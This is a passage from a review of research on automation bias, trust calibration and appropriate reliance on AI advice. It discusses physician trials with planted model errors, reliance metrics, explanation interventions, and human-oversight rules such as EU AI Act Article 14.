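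The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that varied the number of tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected the automation's failures very well when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. People who also had to steer and manage fuel by hand did much worse when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Later experiments found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare failures. In another experiment, participants were substantially better at detecting failures after doing the monitoring task themselves for ten minutes.

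Trust could still affect where people direct their attention. A pilot who trusts the engine monitor can concentrate on steering, while one who distrusts it may keep checking it. But a pilot with too much to do may also neglect the monitor without trusting it. Moray pointed out that an operator should weigh the effort of looking against the chance of a failure, so someone who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may be monitoring it as well as possible, even if they miss a rare failure. To show that operators are complacent, researchers therefore need a standard for how often operators should look.

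Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, found that people with high complacency scores detected more failures than low scorers, which also seems to count against overtrust as the cause. But they tested only 24 people, none of them pilots, and divided them both by score and by whether the automation's reliability was constant. Within the high-scoring group, people with higher scores tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.42), which suggests that complacent attitudes hurt detection, the opposite of what the comparison between groups suggests.

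The complacency scale also asked about automation in general, including whether people felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Someone can trust cash machines and still distrust a particular engine monitor. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people overtrust the system they are using.

### Physicians and wrong advice from a language model

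The same question arises when the aid is a language model that gives reasons for its advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received advice without errors. The other group received advice with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six cases, and its diagnostic reasoning scores were about 14 percentage points lower.

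The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result does not depend on how often GPT-4o makes mistakes. The harm from a wrong answer may have been greater than 14 points. If the gap is an average over all six cases and came entirely from the three with errors, it was about 28 points on those three. Consulting the advice was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

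Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Both groups had the same AI tool and differed only in whether its advice contained errors. A physician might have made the same mistakes after reading those errors in a textbook or hearing them from a colleague. To show that automation was responsible, a trial would need a group that received identical errors from a human source. A group without advice would also help show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone.

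The objection applies less to Skitka's finding on omission errors. The aid failed to announce six events but gave no wrong information about them, and its users missed far more of these events than people who had no aid. Skitka's commission errors are more like the physicians' mistakes, because the study had no group that received the same wrong instructions from a person. But the students had a gauge or map they knew was accurate, while the physicians had to weigh the advice against their own reading of the case. Accepting a plausible but wrong diagnosis is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to check than obeying an instruction that a reliable gauge contradicts.

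A 2026 trial with 72 physicians tested whether a nudge could reduce automation bias. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without restricting people's options. A nudge that makes physicians check more carefully could be useful whichever side is right about the first trial. But its success would not settle that dispute, because careful checking also catches human errors.

Researchers can also study the problem by changing when physicians see the advice while keeping the advice the same. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The content of the advice alone cannot explain that difference. But a colleague's opinion might have the same effect if it came first, so here too researchers would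 need to include a human adviser to show that the effect is specific to automation.

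## Reliance on AI advice and human oversight of AI

AI researchers kept Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. But they began to ask what causes a person's trust, not only whether its level is right, and to assess reliance one decision at a time.

### Warranted trust

Trust can match capability by luck. Suppose a user trusts a medical app to be right 90% of the time because it looks polished, and its advice happens to be right that often. By Lee and See's definition, this trust is well calibrated. But if an update made the advice worse without changing the design, the user would trust the app as much as before.

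Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to keep a particular "contract", such as diagnosing correctly or not discriminating by race. To test whether trust is warranted, a researcher measures it, makes the system better or worse at keeping the contract, and measures trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The app user's trust would not change, so it is unwarranted, although it does no harm while the app stays good. In the two colour-identification experiments, participants' trust did not follow the aid's reliability, so they would also do badly on this test. A researcher who takes the second measurement too soon could mistake slow trust for unwarranted trust, because in Gao and Lee's model trust takes several steps to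 catch up with a change in capability.

Jacovi and colleagues also show why overall accuracy can be a poor guide to what a user should trust. They compare two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no question. One answers at random, while the other is more likely to be right about some kinds of people than others, and an explanation reveals which kinds. A user can get good advice from the second model by following it only for the people it is more likely to be right about. So on their account, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. Lee and See's idea of resolution concerned levels of capability, but here it applies to single answers.

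### Telling correct advice from incorrect

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this idea into a pair of measurements. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The researchers set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those. They calculate two rates from the rest:

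- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person was wrong and the AI right in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where the person was right and the AI wrong in which the person held firm.

Suppose a person and an AI work through 100 cases, and the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Final answers correct |
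|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. The pair gets 78 cases right. The person alone would get 60 and the AI alone 80, while a person who always knew which of the two to believe would get 90. The advice helped this person a great deal, but always copying the AI would have been slightly better. If the person had kept their own answer in seven of the ten cases instead of four, the pair would have got 81 right, one more than the AI alone.

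Many earlier studies used a simpler measure, which counts how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, whatever they thought at first. By that measure, the same person accepts 74 of 80 correct pieces of advice (92.5%) and rejects only 4 of 20 incorrect ones (20%). The first figure is higher than 0.8 because it includes 50 cases where the person's initial answer was already right, and the second is lower than 0.4 because it includes ten where the initial answer was wrong.

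Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, so the pair in the example fails this demanding standard. If an AI is better than the person on average and its errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is to follow it every time. That policy can only equal the AI's score, so it would never count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues recognise this difficulty and consider only tasks where a good share of the errors do have a pattern.

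Reported trust can be a poor substitute for measuring behaviour directly. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, people's reliance fell less than their reported trust.

### Do explanations and warnings help?

With two rates, researchers can tell whether an explanation improves people's judgement or just makes them more willing to agree. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed half of the participants which words had influenced the AI. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% without explanations and 69% with them). A designer would hope for this pattern, although the increase in relative AI reliance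 was only just significant. The experimenters had also picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, when its normal accuracy was 86%, so the explanations would affect people's overall accuracy differently in ordinary use.

Other explanations have made people agree with AI advice more often without making them better at judging it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode about 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them, and the experimenters warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

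*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found similarly mixed results. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, harmed it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Making people think before they accepted advice tended to help, as did giving them a second opinion. Several kinds of explanation made no difference, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. The count is only a rough guide, because the harmful group includes conditions that are not meant to improve reliance, such as a difficult task. Twenty of the studies tested novices. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust and found none in a real workplace.

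Lee and See advised designers to tell users what a system can and cannot do. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a version of this advice with 418 members of the British public. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of the chance of melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, each participant received one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second showed the AI being confident, the third showed it being unconfident, and the fourth showed one example of each. The fifth also showed one of each, but added a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

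The warning had no reliable effect on how well participants' overall trust in the system was calibrated. It did affect their ratings of individual predictions, but the difference was significant for only some of the measures of the AI's performance that the researchers compared the ratings with. Participants' calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. The set of cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction explained only about 3% more.

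Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of a system matters more than what they learn about it in advance. Part of that difference may come from how they measured calibration. They used the distance between a trust rating and the AI's performance, which in most of their comparisons meant its performance on the cases in the set. That distance would vary from set to set even if everybody gave the same ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction a further 5%.

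The experiment is also a limited test of Lee and See's advice. The experimenters warned participants that the AI was fragile, but didn't tell them which of the 15 predictions to doubt. They also didn't reveal which predictions were correct, so participants had little to learn from. Because participants didn't have to act on any prediction, the results concern trust, not reliance. Still, they suggest that a general warning at the start is a weak way to calibrate trust.

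People with expertise and feedback can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the AI could answer for the team unless the players muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting it, though they usually did so later than they should have. In another part, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' suggestions, and then gave a final answer. The players did better with this help than they or the AI systems did alone, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

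When players and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose an answer was hardly better than chance. Agreement could also mislead the players. When one of the two systems gave the same wrong answer as a player and the other gave the correct one, the player failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Rules that require human oversight

Lawmakers increasingly expect people to catch AI errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined in the article as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically.

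Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product.

Knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. In Skitka's second experiment, training students about it significantly reduced only their commission errors. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no significant benefit from a second crew member, but those pairs worked side by side, and separate checks may catch more errors.

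In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and argued that they assume abilities people mostly lack, such as judging an algorithm's quality and knowing when to override it. He argued that such policies may do harm by reassuring the public about flawed algorithms and shifting the blame for errors onto the people who were supposed to catch them. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works.

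One reply is that lawmakers can state the duties in a form researchers can measure. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, does this for the rules on using AI in New York's courts. A model rule that judges there may adopt requires people who file documents to understand an AI tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to review its output carefully. Williams interprets the first duty as calibration. Williams interprets the related duty, to check output in proportion to the task, as functional specificity, because meeting it requires knowing where the tool is weak. Reviewers' performance is then measured by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

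Anyone setting a minimum for these rates would have to define them carefully. The person in the 100-case example catches 20% of the AI's errors if every error counts, but 40% if we count only errors on cases where the person already had the right answer. The first figure is more useful to a client who wants to know how many errors will get through, and the second is a better measure of whether the AI's advice led the person to abandon a correct answer.

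Williams concedes that the evidence for such rates does not yet exist for legal AI, and that courts and bar associations have substituted procedures for it. In one Mississippi case, a lawyer filed documents containing fabrications even though the law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. Reviewing the output also cannot catch some errors. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but has to redo the research to find out whether the AI left out a controlling precedent.

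Measuring the two rates would show whether people can do what a rule asks of them, which is the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. People may be unable to do so in some tasks, so this reply does not refute Green. Williams points to a precedent in the software that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit. Courts have accepted this software for more than a decade because researchers can check a sample of the documents and estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

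Lee and See advised giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. When a reactor fault develops within seconds, an operator's right to overrule the protective system is of little use, and using it in haste could make matters worse. This advice is hard to reconcile with any rule that a human must approve or be able to reverse every decision. Article 14 is more flexible because it requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate. For very fast decisions, people can exercise useful control only beforehand, by deciding the conditions under which the system may act and testing how it behaves in them.

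### When there is no known correct answer

Every measure so far depends on knowing which answers were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions don't meet this condition. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The AI was right about the distance, and the hiker was right to trust it on that point, but this is little help in judging whether the hiker decided well.

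Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable standard for judging the AI, and a problem whose goals and options are already settled. A hiker advised by an AI, for example, could also wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced, and a study that recorded only whether the hiker accepted the advice would miss these options. An AI may also change what its user wants, and with it the standard by which the user judges the advice. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but object to its use as a general account of good decisions with AI.

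Lee and See's definitions answer part of this objection because they define trust by the user's goals, and the hiker's goal was to get home safely. An AI that considers only distance has little capability to achieve that goal, so a hiker who trusts it to choose the route is overtrusting it, however accurate its distances are. But this answer works only if the hiker knows the goal and can say what would count as reaching it. It does not help someone who is still working out what they want, such as a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

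Another response is to define good reliance more rigorously. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Ziyang Guo, Jessica Hullman and colleagues start with the value of each decision under each outcome and calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the information available. They then divide a real person's shortfall from that ideal into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases.

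In the 100-case example, the person and the AI disagree in 40 cases where one of them is right. The AI is right in 30 of these, and the person follows it in 30, 24 times correctly and 6 times wrongly. The person therefore relies on the AI exactly as often as they should, and would score 90 if they did so in the right cases. If the cases contain enough information to tell who is right, the whole shortfall of 12 comes from poor discrimination. Urging this person to trust the AI more would achieve little, because even following it every time would add only two correct answers.

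Benk and Sokol answer that this framework assumes what they say is missing. It requires knowing what each outcome is worth and what the best possible decision would be, so it works only once someone has settled what the problem is. That seems right, and it limits where researchers can apply the measure. They can use it to find exactly what went wrong in the hotel-review task. In the hiker's case, somebody would first have to do most of the deciding, by judging how much a shorter walk is worth against a higher risk of injury.

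### Models that do many tasks and keep changing

General-purpose models make calibration harder because their capability varies so much from task to task. A lawyer who has found a model reliable at summarising short documents may then use it to draft arguments from hundreds of pages, but its record on summaries is poor evidence of how well it will do this. Trusting the model equally on every task would repeat the mistake of Ben in the earlier example, who trusted good and bad functions almost equally. Users need evidence about particular tasks, and Williams would label each result with the type of task, the length of the input and the version of the tool.

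Each new release can also make the evidence out of date, and Williams notes that performance may shift even within a named version. A release is in effect the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose, since it changes the model's capability while its name and appearance stay much the same. If the model has clearly become better or worse at a task but a user trusts it for that task as much as before, the user is probably trusting the brand or the interface.

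Repeating the measurements for every task and release would take a lot of work, and more as models improve and make fewer errors. A researcher needs roughly 90 model errors to estimate how often reviewers catch them to within ten percentage points. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 1,800 cases for a single task and version. Researchers can save effort by planting errors, as in the trial with physicians in Pakistan, but reviewers may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than the model's own.

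Much of what these models produce also can't be judged simply right or wrong. A user may keep two paragraphs of a draft, rewrite a third and take only an idea from the fourth. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have developed measures of reliance mostly on classification tasks, where a person accepts or rejects a single answer, and have barely begun to adapt them to text that people edit.
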